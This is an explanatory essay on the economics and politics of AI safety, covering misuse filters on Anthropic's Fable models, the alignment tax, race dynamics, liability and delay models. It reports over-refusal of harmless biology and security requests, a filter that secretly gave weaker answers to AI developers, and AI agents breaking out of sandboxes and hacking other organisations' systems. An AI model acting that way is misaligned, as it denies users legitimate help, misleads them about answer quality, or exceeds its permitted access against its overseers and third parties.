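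These gains help anyone who uses the software, but the guarantees are narrow. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) notes that they cover 239 starting points within the libraries and apply to a mathematical model of one kind of computer. A program can also run without crashing and give the wrong answer. To rule that out, someone must first state exactly what the right answer is. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for a common compression format matches its published specification, but no such specification exists for good medical advice or a fair summary of a meeting.

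### Harmless requests that the filters block

Anthropic made Fable's filters stricter than it would have liked so that it could release the model sooner. At launch, it said the filters triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. It has since loosened them several times.

| Date | Model | Change in blocked requests |
|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | Fable 5 | 85% fewer in biology |
| September 2026 | Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer in security, per session of its programming tool |
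| November 2026 | Fable 5.2 | About 40% fewer in biology and 60% fewer in security than Fable 5.1 |

*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports the November figures and puts the overall drop at 55 percent. Compounded, the reductions come to about 91 percent in biology and 84 percent in security, compared with Fable 5's earlier filters. This is a rough estimate because Anthropic measured the changes on different sets of products. Fewer blocks also does not necessarily mean fewer mistakes, since switching the filters off would remove every block. Anthropic says the newest filters are as robust as the previous ones.

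The five percent of sessions affected were unevenly spread, so some users lost much more than others. Fable 5 started out with almost all biology questions blocked. Silicon Canals describes tests by journalists in which questions about mRNA vaccines, the basic mechanisms of cancer, and even "What are mitochondria" went to the weaker model. A researcher at the Institute for Disease Modeling, part of the Gates Foundation, reported that the filter was triggered almost as soon as a new session began, which means close to 100 percent of that researcher's sessions were affected.

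The August update mostly helped patients, students and doctors. Even afterwards, Anthropic wrote that Fable "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development". Filtering is difficult because harmful and useful work can look the same, and the request alone does not always show what the person intends. To make a live vaccine, for example, scientists have to grow the germ it protects against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came out of research on snake venom.

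These restrictions affect the field where Anthropic itself hopes for the largest benefits. Its protein designers used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold, but a biologist who has only Fable doesn't get that speedup. Vetting is meant to give such researchers access, but it takes time and leaves some people out. In September, Mythos 5.1 was available only to some American organisations, and the biology programme had just enrolled its first participants. Anthropic has since expanded its programmes, but a small laboratory in a poor country may still find it harder to pass verification than a large drug company does.

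Security professionals have a similar complaint. Since September, Fable has been allowed to look for flaws in software, but it still hands off requests to write code that exploits a flaw or to do penetration testing, in which a defender attacks a system with the owner's permission. One company's filters do not affect an attacker who uses another company's model, so in some cases they restrict only the defender.

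Other people face smaller problems. Anthropic requires businesses that use Fable to let it keep their data for 30 days by default, so that it can look for attacks spread over many requests. Firms with strict privacy rules had trouble with this, and in September Anthropic made an exception for eligible customers while it built a system that stores the data on the customers' own servers. Independent testers were also affected. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, published by Andrew Ng's education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that Anthropic's programming tool recorded a switch to the weaker model in a separate log rather than in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model they had tested.

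Anthropic's Fable 5 at first had a filter that gave weaker help to people developing advanced AI models, without telling them. The filter affected only about 0.03 percent of traffic. Fortune (2026) reported that the company made it visible after protests and said, "We made the wrong tradeoff". Secretly weakening answers does more harm than refusing openly, which takes up some of a user's time. A researcher can draw false conclusions from a weakened answer, and other users have a reason to distrust even the good answers they get.

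Filters also use computing power. An early version of Anthropic's classifiers, published in 2025, added 23.7 percent to the cost of running the model and raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. That version covered a much narrower range of subjects than Fable's filters did at launch, and the wider range probably caused most of the later increase in blocked requests.

### The alignment tax

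Researchers use the term "alignment tax" for the ability a system loses when its developer makes it safer. Fable and Mythos differ only in their filters, so comparing them measures one part of this loss unusually cleanly. When a task looks like hacking, Fable's filters intervene and a weaker model takes over. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming work, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 percent and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8, according to Anthropic. The filters therefore kept Fable from completing about one in twelve of the tasks it could otherwise do.

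The loss from the filters is too small to measure on a test of scientific research. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports scores of 74.6 percent for Fable and 75.3 percent for Mythos, and the same test had a margin of error of about four points in September. The filters barely affect most work but greatly hinder the few jobs they target, so an average across all users is not very useful.

The comparison doesn't show whether training reduced ability, because both products had the same training. InstructGPT did lose some ability at first, scoring worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests of reading and translation. The researchers removed most of the loss by mixing some of the original next-word prediction back into step 4. In 2023 OpenAI compared GPT-4 before and after such training on a set of exams, and the average scores were almost identical, at 73.7 and 74.0 percent. But the training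 made GPT-4's confidence a much worse guide to whether its answers were right. Before the training, when GPT-4 was 80 percent confident, it was right about 80 percent of the time.

Safety training may do more damage to models that reason at length before they answer. *Safety Tax* (Huang et al., 2025) trained open reasoning models to refuse harmful requests and found that they became worse at reasoning. The loss was much larger when the training examples contained only refusals than when they also included some reasoning, so it depends a good deal on how carefully developers do the training. Outsiders can't measure the loss in the leading models of 2026 because companies don't release versions without safety training. Those models keep getting better at difficult work, so any loss is smaller than the gains from other improvements, but it could still be large.

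### Safety work that speeds up dangerous AI

Some people who worry about catastrophic risk have the opposite complaint, that safety work is harmful when it makes AI more useful, because this speeds up AI development. Training from human feedback helped make ChatGPT good enough to succeed, and ChatGPT's success brought money and talent into AI and set off a race among companies. On this view, alignment researchers brought any danger from AI closer.

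Christiano, who had led the 2017 work, defended it in a January 2023 essay. He accepted that it had sped up AI somewhat, but thought that others would soon have done something similar. He also argued that if researchers had avoided the method, people would have underestimated what models could do, and progress would have come later and more suddenly. We can't test this, because we can't observe how AI would have developed without ChatGPT. The technique is fairly simple, which supports his view that others would have found it, but even a year's delay would matter to anyone who thinks safety research needs as much time as possible.

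The same dispute surrounds Anthropic as a company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which a leading company that cares about safety gets others to copy its practices, but he admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that the strategy leads other companies to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices. He thinks even Anthropic's practices are "woefully inadequate", so the improvement in practices does not justify the race towards superintelligence. He agrees, however, that safeguards solve most of the problems of today's systems.

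This complaint is also a problem for accelerationists. If training from human feedback hastened the AI boom, then claim (c), that safety work slows progress, is false of at least one important piece of safety work.

### Which safety work pays for itself

Training a model to follow instructions is easily worth the cost. It adds little to the expense of training, and customers notice the difference at once. Work that stops a model from cheating on tasks or ignoring limits is also worth the cost, and increasingly so as people leave agents unsupervised for hours or days. Proofs about how software behaves are worth the cost wherever a crash or break-in would be expensive, provided someone can say precisely what the software must never do.

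Misuse filters are more like exhaust controls on a car, which benefit other people but not the driver. The filters protect people whom an attacker would have harmed, while a user whose innocent question is sent to a weaker model is worse off. Filters benefit users as a group only when the developer or the government would otherwise keep the model from them, as happened with Fable in June. In that case, more precise filters benefit users more, and the cuts in blocked requests since August show that more work could have avoided much of the early burden on users.

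Research into failures that have not happened yet gives customers little for now. A method for detecting whether a model is hiding its intentions does not improve the model's answers today, although hospitals or power companies might one day refuse to rely on a model that has not been checked with one. If a model behaved well, its developer would not be able to tell from sales that such a method was missing.

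Pacing makes users wait longer and gives them no benefit in the meantime, so whether it is justified depends on how much it lowers the risk.

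## Whether companies would make AI safe without outside pressure

If people can benefit from AI only when it is safe, the companies that sell it have a reason to make it safe. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, made this point at the White House in September 2026. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) quotes him as saying, "Safety is how trust is earned." Russell would agree, but Huang concludes that no new laws are needed. If companies already want to make AI safe, campaigners and regulators may only add costs.

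### The case for leaving safety to the companies

Steven Pinker made a historical argument for this view in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). He wrote that engineers develop a technology in small steps, test it before they put it to use, and keep adjusting it to make it work better and more safely, and he saw no reason why AI should be different. He even cited Russell, who had remarked that civil engineers don't talk about building bridges that don't fall down, because that is what building bridges means. Pinker trusts what he calls the culture of safety in advanced societies, and it has a good record. By his book's figures, Americans became 99 percent less likely to die in a plane crash over the twentieth century and 95 percent less likely to be killed at work.

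Pinker (2026) returned to the subject in November with *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, which distinguishes "AI safety" from "AI doom". He opens with a scene from *AI 2027*, a forecast in which a superintelligent system cures most diseases, waits until people trust it and then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. The blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the forecast, has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three. Someone who accepts Pinker's distinction can want AI products to be reliable and still think such forecasts don't help make them reliable.

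Company heads have made a more commercial argument, that liability and market forces already give companies reason to make AI safe. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that when several competitors called for a coordinated slowdown in September 2026, Mark Zuckerberg replied that AI companies face "significant liability" if their models cause harm, and that every lab has the "responsibility and incentive" to train its models safely. It also reports Huang's remark that "the market forces are already there" and that each company should pace itself until it is confident in its product. Even Elon Musk, who supports a slowdown, doubts that officials without deep technical knowledge can judge whether a company should release a model.

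David Sacks asked the company heads who wanted to slow down why they needed the government's permission (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*). He also told Anthropic and OpenAI to stop asking for anything in return (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Sacks wants AI companies to be held accountable through product liability, which lets people sue the maker of a defective product. He opposes having officials approve models in advance.

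This is a fair challenge to anyone who runs an AI company and says AI is moving too fast. They can delay their own next model, as Anthropic did in November. But a company that slows down alone may lose customers to a less cautious competitor. Companies that agree to slow down together may need the government's permission, because the agreement may break American antitrust law, which restricts competitors from jointly limiting what they sell.

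### What a culture of safety consists of

In *Human Compatible*, Russell replied to Pinker that a working culture of safety consists of people who point out possible failures and find ways to prevent them, so it makes no sense to cite that culture as a reason for those people to keep quiet. He also noted that advanced societies with such a culture had still produced Chernobyl, Fukushima and global warming.

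The history of Pinker's examples supports Russell. In 1965 the campaigner Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, an attack on American carmakers, and a year later Congress gave the federal government power to set safety standards for cars. From the 1910s, American states made employers pay for injuries at work regardless of who was at fault. Engineers and companies did much of the work that made cars and factories safer, but it is hard to say how much they would have done without the campaigners and the laws, so the fall in deaths does not show that companies would have achieved it alone.

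Pinker can reply that Nader described particular defects in particular cars, whereas a forecast of human extinction gives an engineer nothing to fix. That is true of some forecasts, but fear of catastrophe has also led people to do practical work. Paul Christiano led the 2017 research on training AI from human feedback, a method that made chatbots worth paying for. He has since put the chance of doom soon after AI reaches human level at "50/50", which would make him a doomer by Pinker's standards.

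Russell's reply leaves open whether the warnings must come from outside a company and whether governments should pass laws. A company's own engineers can point out failures, but this helps only if its managers listen. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

### Why a company may spend too little on safety

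A company pays for all of its own safety work, but other people bear much of the harm from an accident. Suppose that an accident with a new AI model would do $10 billion of damage, and that lawsuits and lost customers would cost the company 20 percent of that, or $2 billion. Without safety work, the chance of an accident would be 10 percent. The first precautions would reduce that chance cheaply, and further ones would cost more.

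| Spending on safety | Chance of an accident | Spending plus the company's expected loss | Spending plus everyone's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10% | $200 million | $1,000 million |
| $50 million | 5% | $150 million | $550 million |
| $100 million | 3% | $160 million | $400 million |
| $200 million | 1% | $220 million | $300 million |
| $400 million | 0.5% | $410 million | $450 million |

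The company does best by spending $50 million, which leaves a 5 percent chance of an accident. If everyone's losses count, the best amount is $200 million, which leaves a 1 percent chance. Even careful, well-informed managers could choose the lower figure. Huang is right that market forces produce some safety, since the company would spend something if it bore at least a tenth of the damage. But it would spend $200 million only if it bore more than half.

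Competition makes this worse. Suppose there are two such companies, A and B, and every $50 million of safety work delays a release by a month. A company that releases its model a month before the other takes $60 million of its rival's business. The next table shows A's total cost, including its expected loss from an accident and any business it gains or loses.

| | B spends $50 million | B spends nothing |
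|---|---|---|
| A spends $50 million | $150 million | $210 million |
| A spends nothing | $140 million | $200 million |

Whatever B does, A saves $10 million by skipping the safety work, and B has the same reason to skip it. If both skip it, each has costs of $200 million and a 10 percent chance of an accident, compared with $150 million and 5 percent if both do the work. A rule requiring both companies to spend $50 million on the work would leave both better off, so a company can sincerely ask for such a rule even though it would lose money by following it alone.

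Based on the same figures, the rules companies ask for may be too weak. A rule requiring each company to spend $200 million on safety would be best for everyone taken together, but it would cost each company $220 million, more than it would cost them to have no rule. The example also leaves out what users lose while they wait for a model, and counting that loss could lower the best amount of safety work.

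Real companies may bear more or less than 20 percent of the harm. Liability increases their share, and this is the best argument Sacks and Zuckerberg have. If A and B had to pay for all the damage, each would spend $100 million despite the rivalry. But liability is also outside pressure, because legislators and courts decide who has to pay.

The European Union is about to increase that pressure. Constantin notes that its strict liability rules start on 9 December 2026. A person harmed by defective software, including AI, will not have to prove that the maker was careless. The rules cover injuries to individuals and damage to their personal property and data, so they would not have helped a company such as Hugging Face recover the cost of the break-in by OpenAI's agents.

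Liability works much less well for catastrophes, because a court cannot take more from a company than it owns. According to Basu, Anthropic's leaked share prospectus described a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion and warned investors that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that Covid-19 would cost the United States alone about $16 trillion. If AI helped someone start a pandemic on that scale, even a company worth $2 trillion could pay for only an eighth of the damage. If AI caused human extinction, nobody would be left to sue. The company's managers would die too, which gives them a strong personal reason to be careful, but their lives would be a tiny part of the loss.

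Lawsuits work better for harm that victims can trace to one product and that the company can afford to pay for, such as the harm alleged in the case against Character.AI. Users also notice many smaller failures and can switch to another company's model. For these harms, the view that companies have enough reason to act is fairly convincing, provided courts hold them liable.

### Companies that share a reputation

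An accident at one company can also hurt its competitors. In theory this gives each company a reason to care about the others' safety, as reactor owners did when they founded their own inspection body after Three Mile Island. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about that body *Hostages of Each Other*, and Bhardwaj uses the same image for AI companies. The accidents he fears include an AI shutting down an electricity grid or a city's water supply.

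He also describes how being hostages can make companies less careful. When one pushes ahead recklessly, the others may feel compelled to follow, and when one releases a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, the others may take this as permission. A shared reputation also lets each company rely on the others' caution. If six companies all benefit from public trust in AI, each gets only part of the benefit from the trust its safety work earns.

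American reactor owners had two advantages in dealing with this. Most of them sold electricity in separate regions, so they could tell each other about mistakes without helping a competitor, whereas AI companies compete for the same customers and guard their methods. The law also gave reactor owners a direct financial stake in one another's safety, through a shared fund of a kind that doesn't exist for AI. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as later amended, if an accident does more damage than the plant's own insurance covers, the owners of all the other large reactors have to contribute. The maximum contribution is currently more than $150 million per reactor.

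The self-driving car industry suggests that a shared reputation may not matter much. Waymo kept growing after California suspended Cruise, so it had less to fear from a competitor's accident than a reactor owner did. But general-purpose AI could be more like nuclear power. The Australian government is planning rules for the whole industry after an incident caused by one company's agent.

Musk has proposed that AI companies give competitors a week or two to review each new model for safety. He argues that competitors have the expertise and an incentive to "keep the others honest". But they also have an incentive to exaggerate problems that would delay a rival, so somebody neutral would have to settle disagreements. Demis Hassabis wants a standards body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a self-regulator with legal backing that American brokerage firms fund and that polices them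 under the supervision of a government agency.

### Amodei's race to the top

Dario Amodei, who supports regulation, also thinks competition can make companies safer through a "race to the top", in which they copy one another's responsible practices. He distinguishes this from rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

Amodei's main example is hiring. When people accept a job at Anthropic because of one of its practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few candidates have done so, the other companies "become much more interested" in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect, and competitors can copy safety techniques that Anthropic publishes. He compares this to Adam Smith's invisible hand because nobody has to coordinate it.

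There is some evidence that companies copy one another's safety commitments. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 that tied its safeguards to how dangerous its models became. OpenAI published a comparable framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. In September 2026 Amodei promised to give independent evaluators "employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops, and OpenAI made the same commitment. Government pressure also contributed. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments got sixteen companies to promise to publish such frameworks, and Meta and xAI published theirs only after that.

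Copying can also make companies less careful. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had really changed, and to announce any adjustment publicly.

The race to the top works best for practices that outsiders can see and that are cheap to copy. A job candidate can find out whether a company has published a safety policy, but can't easily tell whether the company would follow it if that meant losing its lead. In 1959, for comparison, Volvo introduced the three-point seat belt that cars still use, and it let other manufacturers copy the patented design for free. American carmakers did not fit shoulder belts to all their new cars until a federal standard required them in 1968.

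Amodei does not think that example is enough. He calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real" and now proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and outside evaluators, along with limits on the pace of development. He argues that the race to the top works better for a company in the lead, so the strategy requires Anthropic to be successful. His view that the strategy needs help from the law carries more weight because he has an interest in believing in it.

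### Whether safety rules protect large companies

Critics suspect that company heads ask for regulation because it would hurt their competitors. Economists use the term "regulatory capture" when an industry shapes rules to its own advantage. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

Matthew Petti made a broader version of the charge in Reason, a libertarian magazine, in September 2026. He argued that would-be regulators, including leaders of the AI industry, are trying to keep AI in the hands of an "unaccountable monopoly". He said they are driven more by a shared, almost religious belief in superintelligence than by greed. A ban on uncontrolled research, he wrote, would leave the public unable to understand AI or defend itself against harmful uses. He also noted that even in the happier ending of *AI 2027*, the US government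 forces all the AI companies to consolidate under the president's control.

Rules can favour large companies. If complying with a law costs $20 million, a company with $100 billion in yearly revenue spends 0.02 percent of that revenue, while a start-up with $100 million spends 20 percent. Large companies are also more likely to be present when officials write the rules. In August 2026 the White House discussed a new voluntary framework for advanced models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies. It kept the rulebook private, and smaller developers were unhappy about it, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026).

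Alexander (2026) argues in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that the companies' warnings are not a scheme, because experts outside the companies are just as worried, the company heads gave the same warnings before they had companies, and such a plot would be "incredibly dumb".

Alexander cites the AI Impacts survey of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half gave at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or something similar. He adds that Yann LeCun, who is not worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion. Others risked losing money by speaking out. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticize it, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Some of Alexander's examples are less independent than he suggests. He says that neither Geoffrey Hinton nor Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, was affiliated with a major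 AI company, but Hinton had spent ten years at Google before he resigned to give his warning.

His evidence about Amodei is stronger. In October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he did not work in the technology industry, Amodei debated the risks of superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. The transcript runs to 62 pages. In 2017, while at OpenAI, Amodei said on a podcast that he hoped AI organisations could be made to cooperate on safety. He also hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI companies to prevent an arms race. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win.

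Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, is not a neutral judge, but these dates are hard to reconcile with the idea that Amodei invented his fears to sell a product or burden his competitors. Even if his fears are sincere, the charge that the rules he wants would help large companies could still be true. The economist Bruce Yandle explained in 1983 how a law can have both moral and self-interested supporters, using the example of laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because they could then sell more illegal alcohol.

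It therefore makes more sense to examine each rule than its supporters' motives. A licence that only a few companies can afford would concentrate power, as Petti fears. California's law on advanced AI, which Anthropic endorsed in 2025, imposes most of its duties only on companies that develop very large models and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. It burdens Anthropic and OpenAI and mostly spares start-ups, though it might miss a small company with a dangerous model. Technical research that anyone can read and use does not keep competitors out.

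### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, along with Brockman for OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Two of the signatories, Zuckerberg and Huang, had argued two weeks earlier that companies could manage safety on their own.

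The accord is voluntary and calls for four layers of control, described by Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

1. Controls inside the company monitor what its models can do and how well they are aligned, during both training and use. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from breaking into other systems.
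2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees all this and receives the reports.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. No law requires them to do any of this. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves, though its text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

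At a meeting with officials on 3 December, the signatory companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, they will also "aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by that date.

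In *Why the Trump Cabinet Opted for Existential AI Risks*, Steinbock (2026) objects that nobody can enforce these promises. If an auditor finds a dangerous capability, he asks, who can make the company stop using the model? He accepts that voluntary standards can take effect faster than laws, but he expects companies to put profit first when safety work would slow them down.

Another weakness is that a company hires and pays its own auditor, so it can look for a lenient one. The energy company Enron had an outside auditor when it collapsed in an accounting scandal in 2001, and Congress responded by setting up a board to inspect the auditors of public companies. The accord may still have some indirect legal force, because a company that falsely tells customers or investors that it has these controls could face a case for deceiving them.

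Sacks treated the accord as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility", while Amodei called it only "a start". The accord shows that companies will promise a good deal without a law. But they made these promises at the president's table, after their models had broken into other organisations' systems and more than a thousand of their employees had publicly asked the government to act. The accord is therefore poor evidence that they would have made the same promises without outside pressure.

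The accord could still reduce the pressure of rivalry. Each of the two companies in the example would be better off doing the safety work if it could be sure the other was doing it too. Promises alone do not provide that assurance, but auditors could if the companies let one another, or the government, see the findings. Under the accord, however, the auditors report to a committee of the company's own board. Developers outside the six, including those in China, have promised nothing.

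## Weighing the cost of delay against the reduction of risk

Rules that make companies more careful may also slow them down, and so may voluntary safety work. This is the concern behind claim (c). Judging whether a given delay is justified requires an estimate of how much it would reduce risk. It is not enough to know that delay leads to deaths or that extinction would lead to more.

### How long a lower risk is worth waiting for

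The earlier formula for AI's expected value had no term for time. To add one, suppose that AI's benefits lose a fixed share of their value, *d*, for each year they arrive late. As before, *p* is the chance of catastrophe and *B* is the value of the benefits. AI that arrives after *t* years is then worth

(1 − *p*)*B* / (1 + *d*)^*t*

This version leaves out *L*, which is whatever people lose in a catastrophe besides AI's benefits. Suppose that a delay would lower *p* from 10 to 5 percent and that *d* is 2 percent a year. AI is then worth 0.90*B* without the delay and 0.95*B*/1.02^*t* with a delay of *t* years. The two are equal when 1.02^*t* = 0.95/0.90, or when *t* is about 2.7 years, so the delay is worthwhile only if it is shorter than that.

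*B* is on both sides of the comparison and cancels out. If an accelerationist and a sceptic agree about the risk and *d*, they should therefore accept the same delay, even if the accelerationist thinks AI will be worth a thousand times as much as the sceptic does. The table shows the longest worthwhile delay for other figures.

| Fall in the risk | *d* = 1% | *d* = 2% | *d* = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
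| From 10% to 9% | 1.1 years | 7 months | 3 months |
| From 10% to 5% | 5.4 years | 2.7 years | 1.1 years |
| From 50% to 25% | 41 years | 20 years | 8 years |

Including *L* again strengthens the case for waiting, because a catastrophe then does harm beyond destroying the benefits. With *B* at 1,000 and *L* at 100, halving a 10 percent risk is worth about three years of waiting at 2 percent a year. If *L* is as large as *B*, halving the risk is worth more than five and a half years.

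Nobody knows the right value of *d*. It has to account for both impatience and the people who die before the benefits reach them, about 0.75 percent of the world's population each year. People who disagree about how quickly to develop AI may agree about the danger and differ only on the value of *d*.

### Counting lives

Marc Andreessen's complaint was that delay kills people, so it makes sense to measure the benefit of delay in lives too. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) says that about 170,000 people die every day, which is 62 million a year. Suppose that AI would prevent 30 million of these deaths a year. Extinction would kill about 8.2 billion people. A year's delay would then save as many lives as it lost, on average, if it lowered the chance of extinction by 30 million divided by 8.2 billion, or about 0.4 percentage points. If the risk were 5 percent, lowering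 it to 4.6 percent would be enough.

That threshold moves a good deal when the assumptions change.

| Assumption | Cut in extinction risk that justifies a year's delay |
|---|---|
| AI would prevent 30 million deaths a year | 0.37 points |
| AI would prevent all 62 million | 0.76 points |
| Each person saved gains 10 years, and each person killed loses 40 | 0.09 points |
| Ten future people count for every living one | 0.03 points |
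| The delay has only one chance in ten of buying any safety | 3.7 points if it works |

A better heart drug might give an 80-year-old ten more years, while extinction would take about forty years from the average person. A year's delay therefore does much less harm when measured in years of life lost instead of deaths. But if AI could stop ageing, each person it saved would gain as many centuries as each person killed in a catastrophe would lose, and the threshold would return to about 0.4 points.

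Delaying AI by a year might also delay cures by less than a year. Bostrom points out that new treatments must go through long clinical trials and then take time to reach most of the world. If trials are the bottleneck, discovering a drug slightly later might not make much difference to when patients get it.

The last row of the table is the hardest case for supporters of delay. A pause that will probably achieve nothing is worth the delay only if it would achieve a great deal when it does work.

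### People who do not exist yet

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) gives the best-known argument for extreme patience, but begins with a case for speed. An advanced civilisation could one day settle our local supercluster of galaxies, which has roughly 10^13 stars. If ten billion people could live around each star, the supercluster could hold 10^23 people at a time. Every second of delay in settling it means that more than ten trillion people who could have lived never will.

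Bostrom concludes that lowering extinction risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years, even though the figures above seem to make speed matter most. Galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays that people could cause last for years or decades. A year's delay loses roughly a billionth of the total, whereas one percentage point of extinction risk loses a hundredth of it.

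This holds only if nothing else goes wrong during the wait. Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021) weighs the danger of launching a superintelligent system against the other dangers humanity faces until it has one. Suppose that war, engineered pandemics and other such dangers have a 0.1 percent chance each year of ending civilisation, and that safe AI would remove them. Lowering the AI risk from 10 to 9 percent is then worth waiting about 11 years. That is much longer than the seven months in the first table, but far shorter than 10 million years. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent "could turn out to be a rational gamble for humanity".

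Some accelerationists reject the argument from future generations. They say that nobody can predict a policy's effects over millions of years, and that nobody would accept such a prediction as a reason to start a war or block new housing. The comparison is fair to a point, but extinction is unusual because it is permanent, so its long-term effect is easy to predict. Nobody can easily predict, however, whether a delay would prevent extinction or only postpone it.

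A more original objection is that AI differs from an asteroid. An asteroid would leave an empty planet, but an AI that killed everyone would still exist, and might build a civilisation and spread to the stars. On this view, the loss would be the eight billion people now alive, and delaying cures puts the same people at risk. The objection depends on AI systems having lives that matter morally, which nobody has established. It also overlooks that Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes any outcome that would "permanently and drastically curtail" the potential of intelligent life from Earth. A civilisation of machines with worthless goals would do that.

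People who make these objections can consistently accept a one-year delay that lowers extinction risk by ten percentage points and reject a ten-year delay that lowers it by one. If we count only people alive today and suppose that AI would prevent every death, a one-year delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk by at least about 0.8 percentage points, and a ten-year delay only if it lowers the risk by at least about 7.6. Bostrom's 2003 argument would justify both delays.

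Most government decisions give future people far less than full weight. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, warn that the argument from future generations would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today, and that democratic governments cannot adopt it. They argue that the cost-benefit analysis governments already use supports much more spending on preventing catastrophes.

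### Superintelligence as risky surgery

In his 2026 paper, Bostrom counts only people already alive and reaches a result that many accelerationists would welcome. He compares developing superintelligence to heart surgery that may kill a patient who will die without it.

Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live. He also assumes that superintelligence, if it went well, would let everyone keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *p* is the probability that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it immediately gives the average person an expected (1 − *p*) × 1,400 years, compared with 40 if it is never launched. Launching gives the longer life expectancy whenever *p* is below about 97 percent.

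Delaying the launch of advanced AI can be worthwhile if safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe in the meantime. In Bostrom's model, 2.5 percent of people die in each year before the launch, and the risk falls by a fixed percentage each year. Suppose the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year. The people who die during the first year of waiting lose an 80 percent chance of a very long life, which amounts to about 2 percent of the total value. The risk also falls by about 2 points, so waiting a full year gains little, and the best wait is eight months. If the risk starts at 50 percent, the first year of waiting lowers it by 5 points, and the people who die lose only a 50 percent chance of a very long life. The best wait is then more than nine years.

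The general formula for the best wait is

*t* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

Here *p*₀ is the starting risk, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before (1/40) and after (1/1,400) a successful launch. *r* is the rate at which safety research reduces the risk, about 0.105 if the risk falls by a tenth each year. When the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to launch immediately.

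At this rate of progress, the best time to launch under the model is when the risk has fallen to about 19 percent, however high it was to begin with. Many people would be appalled by a policy that accepted nearly a one-in-five chance of killing everyone. The threshold is this high mostly because the model assumes that success would raise life expectancy to 1,400 years. If success raised it from 40 years only to 60, the threshold would be about 6 percent, and the best wait from a starting risk of 20 percent would grow from eight months to almost eleven years.

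The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* show that other assumptions matter too. These figures are again based on the assumption that the risk falls by a tenth each year.

| Assumptions | Best wait if the risk starts at 20% | Best wait if it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| All years of life count equally | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Later years count less, by 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
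| The same, and life after the launch is twice as good | None | 6.7 years |
| The same, and people dislike gambling with their lives | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

If the risk starts at 5 percent, the best choice in all four rows is to launch at once. That was also the median risk AI researchers gave in 2023, so on these assumptions a typical researcher should not want to wait. But if safety research works faster and halves the risk every year, even a starting risk of 5 percent justifies waiting about seven months in the simplest version.

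The model also implies that people disagree about timing partly because their circumstances differ. Someone who is old, ill or poor has less to lose if AI goes wrong and less time to wait for it to become safer, so Bostrom thinks giving extra weight to the worst off shortens the best delay. But Haggstrom, who gives his age as 58 in *Full Speed Ahead*, says he fears that AI will kill him before he is 65. He calls the accelerationism he finds in Bostrom's paper "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

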